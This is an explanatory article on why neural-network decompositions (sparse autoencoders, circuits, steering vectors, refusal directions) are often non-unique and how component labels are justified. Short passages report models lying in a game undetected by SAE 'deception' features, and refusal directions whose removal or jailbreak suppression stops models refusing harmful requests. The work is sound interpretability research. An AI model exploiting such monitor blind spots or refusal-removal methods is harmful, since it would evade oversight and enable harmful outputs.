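# Non-unique decompositions of neural networks and how the labels on their parts are justified

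## Splitting a network into parts and naming them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Developers design a network's architecture and its training, but the training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does, so nobody writes down the procedure the network ends up following. To recover that procedure, researchers break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes these as the three steps of any reverse engineering.

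A decomposition splits a network into parts, called components. A component's label is the words a researcher uses to describe it, such as "plural subject" or "deception". Often several decompositions of one network fit its behaviour equally well but lead researchers to different labels. A label can therefore sound right even if it reflects the method of splitting, or the researcher's expectations, more than the network.

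Subject-verb agreement illustrates the vocabulary. English requires "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular in both, so the choice depends on "key" or "keys", several words back. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces how pythia-1b, an open language model with about a billion weights, makes this choice.

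### Activations, neurons and directions

Pythia-1b splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in 16 layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of 2,048 numbers, called the activation. Attention heads and blocks called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) update this list by adding their outputs to a running total, the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions, so the information that "keys" is plural can reach the position just before the verb. MLPs transform the information at a single position. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, which are single numbers that each pass through a nonlinear function.

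An activation is a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions, and a direction is a unit vector in that space. The dot product of the two measures how strongly the direction is present in the activation. A neuron is the special case where the direction lies along one coordinate axis of its layer.

The nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which gives researchers some reason to look at the axes there, but they have no such reason in the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. If you multiply the embeddings by any invertible matrix M and apply the inverse of M to the weights that follow, the coordinates change but the model's outputs stay the same. Researchers who want meaningful directions in the residual stream must therefore choose them on other grounds.

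Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found one such direction in Google's Gemma 2B. They collected the outputs of a single attention head in layer 13 and computed the direction along which those outputs varied most. Outputs for singular subjects fell towards one end and those for plural subjects towards the other, so they labelled the direction "subject number". Adding a multiple of it to the head's output changed the predicted verb from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. They computed the direction from English sentences, but it also changed the number of the predicted verb in Spanish ones.

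### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Early interpretability work mostly studied single neurons, and some neurons can be understood this way. Elhage and colleagues mention neurons in an image classifier that respond cleanly to curves. Such neurons are rare in language models, where most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads.

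Even when a neuron's role seems obvious, its label may not fit everything it does. Ferrando and Costa-jussà traced the subject-number signal in Gemma 2B to one MLP neuron, number 2069 in layer 13. It promotes "are" and "were" when its value is positive, and "is", "has" and "was" when its value is negative. The label "plural–singular switch" fits these verbs from the experiment, but not the Spanish "continúan" and the Italian "sembrano", which are both plural and yet among the words the neuron promotes most at negative values.

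The superposition hypothesis proposes that neurons are polysemantic because a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, by giving them overlapping directions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference does little harm if each feature is rarely active, because clashes are then rare.

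Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

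### The sparse autoencoder

If features outnumber dimensions, a method that returns at most one direction per dimension will miss most of them. The usual solution is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild the activations of the network under study from a few entries of a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues describe the standard version.

1. Researchers run the network on a large body of text and record the activation h at one chosen place.
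2. An encoder turns h into a longer list of numbers, the sparse code z = σ(Wh + b), where W and b are learned and σ is a nonlinear function that sets many entries to zero. The code is typically several times as long as h.
3. A decoder multiplies the code by the dictionary D, whose columns are directions. The result, Dz, is a weighted sum of the few directions with non-zero entries in z.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to make the loss ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ small, on average over all the recorded activations.

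The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in z, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction quality and sparsity. Counting the non-zero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but small changes to those entries don't change the count, so it provides no gradient for training. The columns of D normally have length one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without making z sparser, by shrinking every number in z and lengthening the columns to compensate. A dictionary feature is one column of D together with the encoder's rule for when it is active.

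A made-up case in two dimensions shows what the penalty does. Let the dictionary hold a "plural" direction (1, 0), a "subject" direction (0, 1) and a "plural subject" direction halfway between them, and let the activation be (1, 1). Plural plus subject rebuilds it exactly, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Plural subject alone also rebuilds it exactly, with a penalty of about 1.41. The loss is lower for the single combined feature, whichever description better matches how later layers use the activation. The sparsity assumption settles the choice here, and the activation by itself does not. (In practice the assumption does not always settle it the same way, since SAEs trained from different random starting points can learn different dictionaries.)

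The rebuilt activation is also approximate. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that inserted the output of an SAE with 16 million dictionary features into GPT-4. The model's text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, produces a particular behaviour. Unlike a dictionary, which only lists parts, a circuit also shows how they work together. For verb agreement in pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues arrived at a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head that carries most of the signal.

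They first measured the behaviour with the agreement gap, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "is" to the probability of "are", averaged over many sentence pairs. The gap should be positive after "The key to the cabinet" and negative after "The keys to the cabinet". In the fully trained model the average gap was 3.48, so the right verb was about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

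Ablation means removing a component, or holding it at a neutral value, to see what changes. Yao and colleagues ran "The key to the cabinet" with the chosen neurons fixed at their average values over many sentences. They defined the neurons' *necessity* as the fraction of the gap that disappeared. If the gap fell from 3.5 to 0.7, for instance, necessity would be 80%.

Activation patching replaces a component's value with the value it took on a different input. Here, one saves the neurons' values on "The keys to the cabinet" and inserts them while the network processes "The key to the cabinet". If the neurons carry the subject's number, the network should now favour "are". Yao and colleagues divide the resulting shift in the gap between "are" and "is" by the shift that comes from changing "key" to "keys" in the input, and call the ratio *sufficiency*. Barez and colleagues use the same word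 for a stricter test, which replaces everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. A circuit can pass the first test while relying on components outside it that the second test would replace.

Patching detects only what differs between the two inputs. Swapping "key" and "keys" locates the components that carry grammatical number but misses those that make the network predict a verb at all.

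An interchange intervention tests whether a patch changes a network's output as an algorithm predicts. The researcher first writes down the algorithm. For subject-verb agreement, it might store the subject's number in a variable N, then output "is" if N is singular and "are" if N is plural. An alignment map specifies which part of the network's activation corresponds to N. The researcher then gives both N and that part of the activation the values they have on another sentence. If the original subject is singular and the other sentence begins "The keys to the cabinet", the algorithm's output changes to "are". If the other sentence begins "The key to the cabinets", the output stays "is", so a component that tracked the nearest noun would fail the test.

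*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers, supposedly by summing the first two and then adding the third. If the network is run on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), and the partial sum from the second run replaces the one in the first, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Without the swap, the outputs are 6 and 15, so producing either of those would fail the test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm produce the same output.

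### Identifiability, and when two explanations conflict

Statisticians call a model's parameters identifiable when the observations and the model's assumptions together determine them uniquely. If the observations show only that a + b = 5, then a = 2, b = 3 fits as well as a = 1, b = 4, and observing the same sum again will not help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes this lack of identifiability from three other problems. The first is estimation error, which comes from limited data or from chance in the procedure. The second is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly. The third is measuring a different quantity from the one in the claim.

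Some ambiguity is harmless. Reordering the columns of a dictionary, or doubling a column while halving its entry in the code, changes nothing of interest. Researchers therefore usually require a dictionary to be identifiable only up to an "equivalence class". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the available evidence. A researcher can still ask what each component means if the class contains only reorderings and rescalings, but the question has no single answer if the class also contains dictionaries that mix the old directions into new ones.

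*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extends the term "identifiable" from parameters to explanations. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a fixed set of tests. The paper treats two explanations as compatible, rather than as rivals, if they describe the same computation at different levels of detail. For example, "the network carries the subject's number forward to the verb" is compatible with "18 neurons feed one attention head, which carries the signal to the final position".

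Two explanations at the same level can conflict over the algorithm or over its location. In "The key to the cabinet", the subject is also the first noun, so an algorithm that stores the subject's number and one that stores the first noun's number both give the right verb on every sentence of this pattern. Explanations conflict over location when one researcher places the subject's number in one attention head and another places it in a different head of the same trained model. The location can also depend on the stage of training. In pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found two heads controlling agreement early on and a third one later. Even at a single stage, a network may contain several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. Both researchers may then be right that their head carries the signal, but wrong that it is the only one that does.

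### Three claims inside a label

A label such as "subject number" looks like one statement but makes three:

- The component is a real unit, a piece that the network's own computation uses as one thing.
- The label says when the component is active.
- The label says what the component does downstream, to later layers and to the output.

Three claims about a component can each fail while the others hold: that it is a unit, that its label describes when it is active, and that its label describes its effect on the output. Sharkey and colleagues note that reading the inputs that most strongly activate a direction often yields a plausible story even if the direction was chosen arbitrarily, so a good account of when something is active does not make it a unit. Such an account also does not show that the component affects the output. Geiger and colleagues constructed a network in which a probe (a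 simple classifier trained on activations) recovers information that plays no part in producing the output. In real language models, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that automatic labels written from activating inputs fail to capture what the components do to the output. Conversely, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a dictionary feature that makes a model produce words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of input.

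Joshi and colleagues point out that someone who asks "Is this the honesty feature?" hasn't specified what they are trying to identify and has assumed that there is only one such feature. For SAEs, they argue, the usual evidence shows that the activations can be reconstructed sparsely, but not that there is only one way to do so. An automatic label that predicts a feature's activity on new text doesn't establish the feature's causal role.

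The distinction matters when someone uses a component labelled "deception" to judge a model. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) took SAE features of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and turned them up or down while asking the model about its own experience. The model almost always said it was conscious when the features were suppressed, and mostly stopped saying so when they were amplified. This would show that the denials were lies only if the features control deception. The paper offers some evidence that they do, since the model scored 0.44 on a truthfulness benchmark with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. However, some of the features have labels about role-play, and a model that is playing a character may also say false things.

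A monitor that watches for deception relies instead on the claim about when the component is active. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) checked that claim on transcripts of a game in which models lied, using published SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Features automatically labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive in most of the deceptive examples, so an auditor who relied on them would have judged most of those examples honest. Only one of the expected features, "secrecy in interactions", responded reliably. Perhaps the inactive features track text about deception rather than deceptive text.

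## Correlated inputs and interchangeable directions

Non-uniqueness can arise even in a linear model with two inputs. Suppose such a model predicts house prices from x1 and x2, which are equal for every house in the data, perhaps because two registers both record the floor area. The formulas 3x1 + x2, 4x1 and 10x1 − 6x2 then give identical predictions, such as 8 for a house with x1 = x2 = 2. But an analyst reading the coefficients would conclude from the first formula that x1 matters three times as much as x2, from the second that x2 is irrelevant, and from the third that x2 lowers the price.

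Any two coefficients that add up to 4 fit equally well. Only data from a house where the registers have different values could narrow the choice. For example, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the formulas give 3, 4 and 10.

*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) defines the general case. Inputs are multicollinear if some weighted sum of them, plus a constant, is zero on all the data and at least one weight is nonzero. Adding such a sum to a fitted model changes its coefficients but not its predictions on that data. In the house example, the sum is x1 − x2.

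Inputs are rarely exactly equal, but they are often nearly equal, which makes the coefficients unstable. In a regression on two inputs with correlation ρ, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the inputs were uncorrelated. For ρ = 0.99 that factor is about 50, so the analyst needs about 50 times as much data for the same precision. The data determine poorly how the effect divides between the two inputs, but they still determine the joint effect well. If the inputs have equal variance, the variance of the sum of the two coefficients is about half what it would be without the correlation.

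### Additive models and concurvity

A generalised additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve. With two inputs, the prediction is f1(x1) + f2(x2) plus a constant. Many people call these models transparent because analysts can plot each curve and read off what each input contributes. The neural additive model is a recent version in which each curve is a small neural network.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, first point out that raising f1 by a constant and lowering f2 by the same constant leaves the model's output unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless, and centring every curve on zero removes it. Concurvity, the nonlinear counterpart of collinearity, is harder to remove. It occurs when some set of permitted curves g1(x1), g2(x2) and so on, not all zero, adds up to a constant on all the data.

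Take x2 = x1². Then x1² − x2 is always zero, so for any number c

f1(x1) + f2(x2) = [f1(x1) + c·x1²] + [f2(x2) − c·x2].

If the target is x2, then c = 0 gives a flat first curve and a rising second one. With c = 1, the first curve is a U and the second is flat. With c = 3, the U is steeper and the second curve falls, so x2 seems to lower the prediction. Checking the raw inputs for correlation can miss this ambiguity, because x1 and x1² have zero correlation whenever x1 is distributed symmetrically around zero.

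Siems and colleagues proposed a remedy called concurvity regularisation, which adds a training penalty proportional to the average absolute correlation between the outputs of each pair of curves. In a test where x2 was the absolute value of x1, the penalty reduced this correlation from 0.92 to about zero. In another test, where the two inputs were identical, the penalised model used one and dropped the other, and was no more likely to keep one than the other. When the inputs had a correlation of 0.9, it more often kept the one the target actually depended on.

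On a standard data set of Californian house prices, Siems and colleagues reduced the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05, but the prediction error rose from 0.59 to 0.66. Across 60 random starts, the importance scores of the inputs varied less than before. However, for strongly correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude, the scores fell into two clusters, which suggests that different starts kept different members of the pair.

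Zhang and colleagues doubt that a single stable answer gives much insight into the data. They generated a target from three inputs, X1, X5 and X6, where X5 was the square of another input, X3, plus a little noise. A model given the three true inputs had an error of 0.528, and one given X3 instead of X5 had an error of 0.539. That difference is about as large as the variation between random starts, so an analyst who didn't know how the data arose could defend either model. In another case, the penalty removed the correlation between two curves but left a nonlinear dependence, so the separate contribution of each input was still unclear. They recommend showing domain experts several good models instead of one.

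### Changing the basis

Collinearity requires inputs that duplicate each other. A dictionary of directions has another freedom, which exists even if no direction duplicates any other. Suppose a dictionary D and a code z rebuild an activation h. For any invertible matrix M,

h = Dz = (DM)(M⁻¹z),

so the dictionary DM with the code M⁻¹z rebuilds h equally well.

Let D contain a "plural" direction (1, 0) and a "subject" direction (0, 1), and let h be (3, 1). The code is 3 for plural and 1 for subject. If the columns of M are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the code becomes (2, 1), because 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1) = (3, 1). An analyst would probably label the new directions "plural subject" and "plural non-subject". Both dictionaries reconstruct every possible activation exactly, so the analyst can't use reconstruction error to choose between them. Almost any M that does more than reorder or rescale the columns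 mixes the labels this way.

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions, such as an SAE's, has both problems. D is determined only up to M. Its columns are also linearly dependent, so even a fixed D allows many codes for the same activation.

Statisticians met the first problem decades ago in factor analysis, which explains a set of observed scores as weighted sums of hidden factors plus noise. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews why the factors are not unique. The standard model assumes that the factors are uncorrelated and have variance one, which rules out most choices of M but still allows every rotation. If the factors are also Gaussian, the rotation can't be determined from the data, because their probability density depends only on distance from the origin, which rotation doesn't change. With ten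 observed scores and ten factors, for example, there are 100 unknown weights but only 55 variances and covariances to determine them. So one psychologist can explain a set of school results by verbal and numerical ability, and another by general ability and a leaning towards words over numbers, with exactly the same fit.

Independent component analysis (ICA) can identify the original directions by assuming that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian. For example, two independent factors, each uniform between −1 and 1, fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, and its coordinates are no longer independent because when one is at its extreme, the other must be zero. The coordinates are independent only along the original axes, whose order, sign and scale ICA cannot determine.

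### When the factors combine nonlinearly

The argument for ICA works only if the observations are weighted sums of the factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the problem with nonlinear mixtures to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For example, given data on people's height and weight, one can replace each person's weight with their percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height. Height and percentile together also determine weight, so height qualifies as an independent factor. But the same construction works starting from weight, or from many smooth mixtures of the two. Hyvärinen and Pajunen extended the result slightly in 1999. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd, because if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could count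 as an independent component.

Further information can make the decomposition unique again. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe proofs of this for time series in which each factor depends on its own past, and for data with an extra observed variable, such as the country in an international study, that changes the factors' distributions enough.

Machine-learning researchers met the same obstacle in trying to learn "disentangled" representations, in which each number tracks one real factor of variation, such as an object's shape or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible from unlabelled data alone. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions make every new factor depend on every old one, yet leave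 the joint distribution unchanged. One can build such a function by rescaling each factor nonlinearly until it is Gaussian, rotating, and then undoing the rescaling. Linear ICA avoids this problem by assuming the factors are non-Gaussian, but that assumption doesn't help when nonlinear rescaling is allowed. The original and scrambled factors generate exactly the same data, so a representation learned only from that data can't be disentangled with respect to both.

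The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real images might have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets with known factors. They compared six training objectives, each at six strengths, with 50 random starts per setting. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and the objective and its strength together explained 59%. The random start accounted for the rest. They also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.

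### The constraint chooses the answer

In each of these cases, many solutions fit and an added constraint picks one. The choice of constraint can change the labels completely. Suppose a network represents two features along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Only one is active at a time, and both are equally common and equally strong, with positive and negative values equally likely. Principal component analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variance, returns directions proportional to (2, 1) and (1, −2). The first lies halfway between the two features and the second contrasts them, so neither matches a feature. A method that looks for the sparsest code returns the original pair, though both pairs reconstruct the activations perfectly.

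A good fit therefore doesn't justify the constraint, which needs a separate defence. Orthogonality is hard to defend for a network in superposition, where features are assumed to overlap. Independence is doubtful for language, since grammatical and topical properties of text tend to occur together. Sparsity can be defended on the grounds that few properties are present in any one input, and under further conditions it can make the dictionary unique. Researchers who study individual neurons rely instead on the claim that the nonlinear function makes the coordinate axes special.

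Someone who studies a trained network also has an advantage over Locatello and colleagues' methods, because they can alter the activations and see how the output changes. Ferrando and Costa-jussà defended their "subject number" label this way. Such experiments show that a direction has an effect, but not whether other directions would have had the same effect.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers v that researchers add to a model's activation h to change its behaviour. They usually compute v by collecting pairs of prompts that differ in a trait, such as polite and rude requests, and subtracting the average activation on one side from the average on the other. The model then runs with h + αv in place of h, where α sets the strength. More polite output may not be enough to justify calling v "the politeness direction".

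In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that this label is unwarranted. For small α, the change in the model's output scores is approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of rates at which each score changes with each coordinate of h. If a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v + v₀ steers the model as v does. These vectors v₀ form the null space of J, which has d − r dimensions if h has d coordinates and J has rank r. Whenever r is smaller than d, there are therefore infinitely many equivalent steering vectors.

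For a language model, the argument holds only approximately. J has one row for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and only a few thousand columns, so its exact rank could equal d, which would leave no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore rely on its *effective* rank, which ignores directions that barely change the output. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so two vectors are equivalent everywhere only if their difference barely changes the output on every prompt.

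They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steering at the middle layer for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v from 50 pairs of prompts. On 100 new prompts, they compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random perpendicular vector, using separate classifiers to score the trait in the outputs. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. In a second test with 50 random vectors per trait, seven of the ten combinations of trait and model averaged below 0.2, and the highest average was 0.29.

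They also computed a second vector for each trait, the direction in which the activations on the prompt pairs varied most. The cosine similarity of the two vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if perpendicular, −1 if opposite) ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Yet the trait scores from steering with either vector differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations.

These results are weaker evidence for a large null space than they appear, because two vectors can have indistinguishable effects either when they are equivalent or when neither has much effect on the chosen scale. The second explanation is worth considering for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions but the scores differed by only 0.19.

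The raw output scores also show that the perpendicular vectors substantially affected the output. When Venkatesh and Kurapath gave the perpendicular vector the same length as v, adding it moved Qwen's scores about as far as v had. For truthfulness, the distances were 118 and 113. They point out that this shift was 27–53% smaller than the one from replacing v with a random vector of equal length, but replacing v also removes v's own effect, so it should cause a larger change. The random vector is almost perpendicular to v, so the replacement moves the activation about √2 times as far as the addition does. If the output responded equally to all directions, this difference alone would make the shift from the addition about 29% smaller. The five figures for Qwen lie between 27% and 33%.

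Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the null space is also indirect. Across 200 prompts, the activations varied noticeably in only about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 116–139 of Qwen's 2,048. But the null space consists of directions that don't affect the later layers, and they acknowledge that they did not verify that these are the same directions in which the activations vary little. When they varied the type of prompt, some differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

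The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that many different vectors, including some that change the output in other ways, are consistent with a classifier's score for one trait. This undermines the inference from "adding v makes the text more polite" to "v is how the model represents politeness".

### One refusal direction or several

The same question arose about how chat models refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they compared activations on harmful and harmless requests and found one direction that controlled refusal. Removing this direction mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

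The experiments could not establish that only one such direction exists, although the title suggests it. The procedure scores many candidate directions and keeps the most effective, so it returns one whether or not others exist. Arditi and colleagues describe the result as closer to an existence proof. They add that the direction's meaning "remains unclear" and that it might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

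In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for other refusal directions by optimising the effect on refusal directly. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all sums of a few perpendicular directions with non-negative weights, so it contains infinitely many directions. Each direction they sampled from a cone was supposed to control refusal, but the effect became less reliable as they added dimensions, especially in smaller models.

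Perpendicular directions need not belong to separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore set a stricter standard, under which removing either direction must leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this standard and still affected refusal, though each new one had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had more effect than removing one, which is some evidence that they have different functions. However, all of them were optimised towards the same target responses, which Wollschläger and colleagues concede may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

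In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two findings. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hateful requests, of questions with missing information, and of requests that treat the model as a person. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4–0.6, but adding almost any of them made the three models they studied refuse nearly everything. The style of the refusals depended on which direction was added. One produced moral judgements, another short expressions of confusion, and another reminders that the model is not human.

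This can happen if each direction is an equal mixture of a shared part and a part of its own, and all these parts are perpendicular to each other. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which looks like a substantial difference, but adding either one pushes the activation equally far along the shared part. Researchers can detect the separate parts by reading the refusals but not by only counting them, so whether two directions are equivalent depends on what the researcher measures. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern with SAEs, where a small core of dictionary features recurred across the kinds of refusal and many others belonged to only one or a few.

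Part of the agreement is a ceiling effect, though. At the strengths reported for Gemma, the model refused at least 93% of harmless requests, and once a model refuses almost everything, its refusal rate no longer shows differences between directions. Removing the directions showed the differences more clearly. In Gemma, removing the direction for any single kind of refusal changed the response to at most 14% of the harmful prompts the model had refused, while removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds changed 81%.

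A shared direction could still carry the wrong label. According to *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of safety in multilingual models, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness, at the end of the user's instruction, and for refusal, just after it. Some jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. In the requests that Arditi and colleagues compared, the harmful ones were also the ones the models refused, so we can't tell from the comparison alone which of the two their direction represents.

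## When a sparse dictionary has a single solution

An SAE's dictionary allows many codes for each activation, and researchers rely on sparsity to single out one. Sparsity does this only if the dictionary's directions differ enough from each other.

Take the two pairs of directions from the change-of-basis example, scale them to length one and put all four in one dictionary: "plural" (1, 0), "subject" (0, 1), "plural subject" (1, 1)/√2 and "plural non-subject" (1, −1)/√2. If a code may use at most two of them, the activation (3, 1) still has several codes:

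- (3, 1) = 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1)
- (3, 1) = 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1)
- (3, 1) = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1)

Any two of the four directions can reconstruct the vector exactly, because two directions that aren't parallel span the plane (though two of the six pairs need a negative coefficient). Each code has two non-zero entries, so counting entries doesn't separate them. The usual SAE penalty does, because it is lowest for the code that mixes "plural" with "plural subject". But a TopK SAE, a common variant, has no such penalty. It keeps the k largest entries of the code, and its reconstruction error is zero for all of these codes.

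### Spark and restricted isometry

A code is k-sparse if it has at most k non-zero entries. Suppose two different k-sparse codes z and z′ rebuild the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and since z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, some set of at most 2k columns of D is linearly dependent. So if every set of 2k columns is linearly independent, an activation has at most one k-sparse code. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* gives the same condition for recovering sparse signals from a few measurements.

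The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, so the condition is that k is less than half the spark. In the example, any two columns are independent and any three are dependent, so the spark is 3. This guarantees unique codes for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

Randomly chosen directions would almost certainly meet this condition in a large network, but the directions an SAE learns may not. In 768 dimensions, random directions almost certainly have a spark of 769, which guarantees unique codes with up to 384 active features, and SAEs typically use fewer than 100. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, because the entries of a standard code can't be negative. An exactly opposite pair would lower the spark to 2. There is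 also no efficient way to compute the spark of a large dictionary.

Spark ignores near-dependence, which matters because SAEs rebuild activations only approximately. The restricted isometry property covers both. A dictionary has it at level δ if every k-sparse code z satisfies

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

In words, the rebuilt vector is almost as long as the code, which means that any k columns are nearly perpendicular. To compare two k-sparse codes, one needs the property for vectors with 2k non-zero entries, since z − z′ can have that many. If both codes rebuild an activation to within an error ε, then ‖D(z − z′)‖ is at most 2ε, and therefore

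‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ).

If the columns are perpendicular, δ is 0 and the codes differ by at most 2ε. If two columns have a cosine similarity of 0.99, δ is at least 0.99 and the bound rises to 20ε or more, which is the same collinearity problem that occurs in regression.

### Learning the dictionary as well

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem about when this problem has a single solution. Suppose two dictionaries of the same size both reconstruct the data exactly from k-sparse codes, and both satisfy the spark condition. If the data contain enough suitably varied activations, the dictionaries are identical apart from the order and scale of their columns.

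For a dictionary with K columns, the number of activations that the theorem shows to be enough is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k columns out of K. With 16 columns and k = 3, that is 940,800 activations. With 16,384 columns and k = 64, it is more than 10³⁶⁰. Far fewer can also be enough. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 examples from 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK SAEs recovered the directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs with a penalty.

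Song and colleagues argue that training moves TopK SAEs towards the theorem's conditions. The architecture fixes the number of active entries, and training reduces the reconstruction error. If the encoder can recover every k-sparse code from the vector that code produces, then no two of these codes produce the same vector, so the spark condition also holds. However, the training loss depends only on how the encoder handles activations in the data, and SAEs trained on real networks never reconstruct those exactly.

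### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. Identifiability is a weaker requirement than finding the concepts a network really uses, but it's a prerequisite, because two runs that find different mechanisms can't both have found the one the network uses.

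They prove that a stable dictionary is not sufficient. For a certain dictionary, every k-sparse encoder has an alternative that achieves the same error bound but activates different features on some inputs. To prove this, they place four directions in one plane, as in the example above, and switch between two pairs of them. The theorem doesn't establish how often SAEs learn dictionaries like this one.

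Unstable codes are as serious a problem for a label as an unstable dictionary. Two runs could produce the same "plural" direction, but the code for "The keys to the cabinet" could use that direction in one run and a "plural subject" direction in the other. A claim about when the "plural" direction is active would then hold for only one of the runs.

Nelson and colleagues get a positive result by relaxing the isometry property. They check only the combinations of columns that arise from taking two inputs in the data and pooling the features active on either, rather than every possible combination. This *approximate* restricted isometry property can be measured, but it gives no guarantee for inputs unlike the data. They prove that two SAEs with this property learn nearly the same dictionary and codes if the reconstruction error is small and the codes are varied enough. The differences between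 the two SAEs go to zero as the error does.

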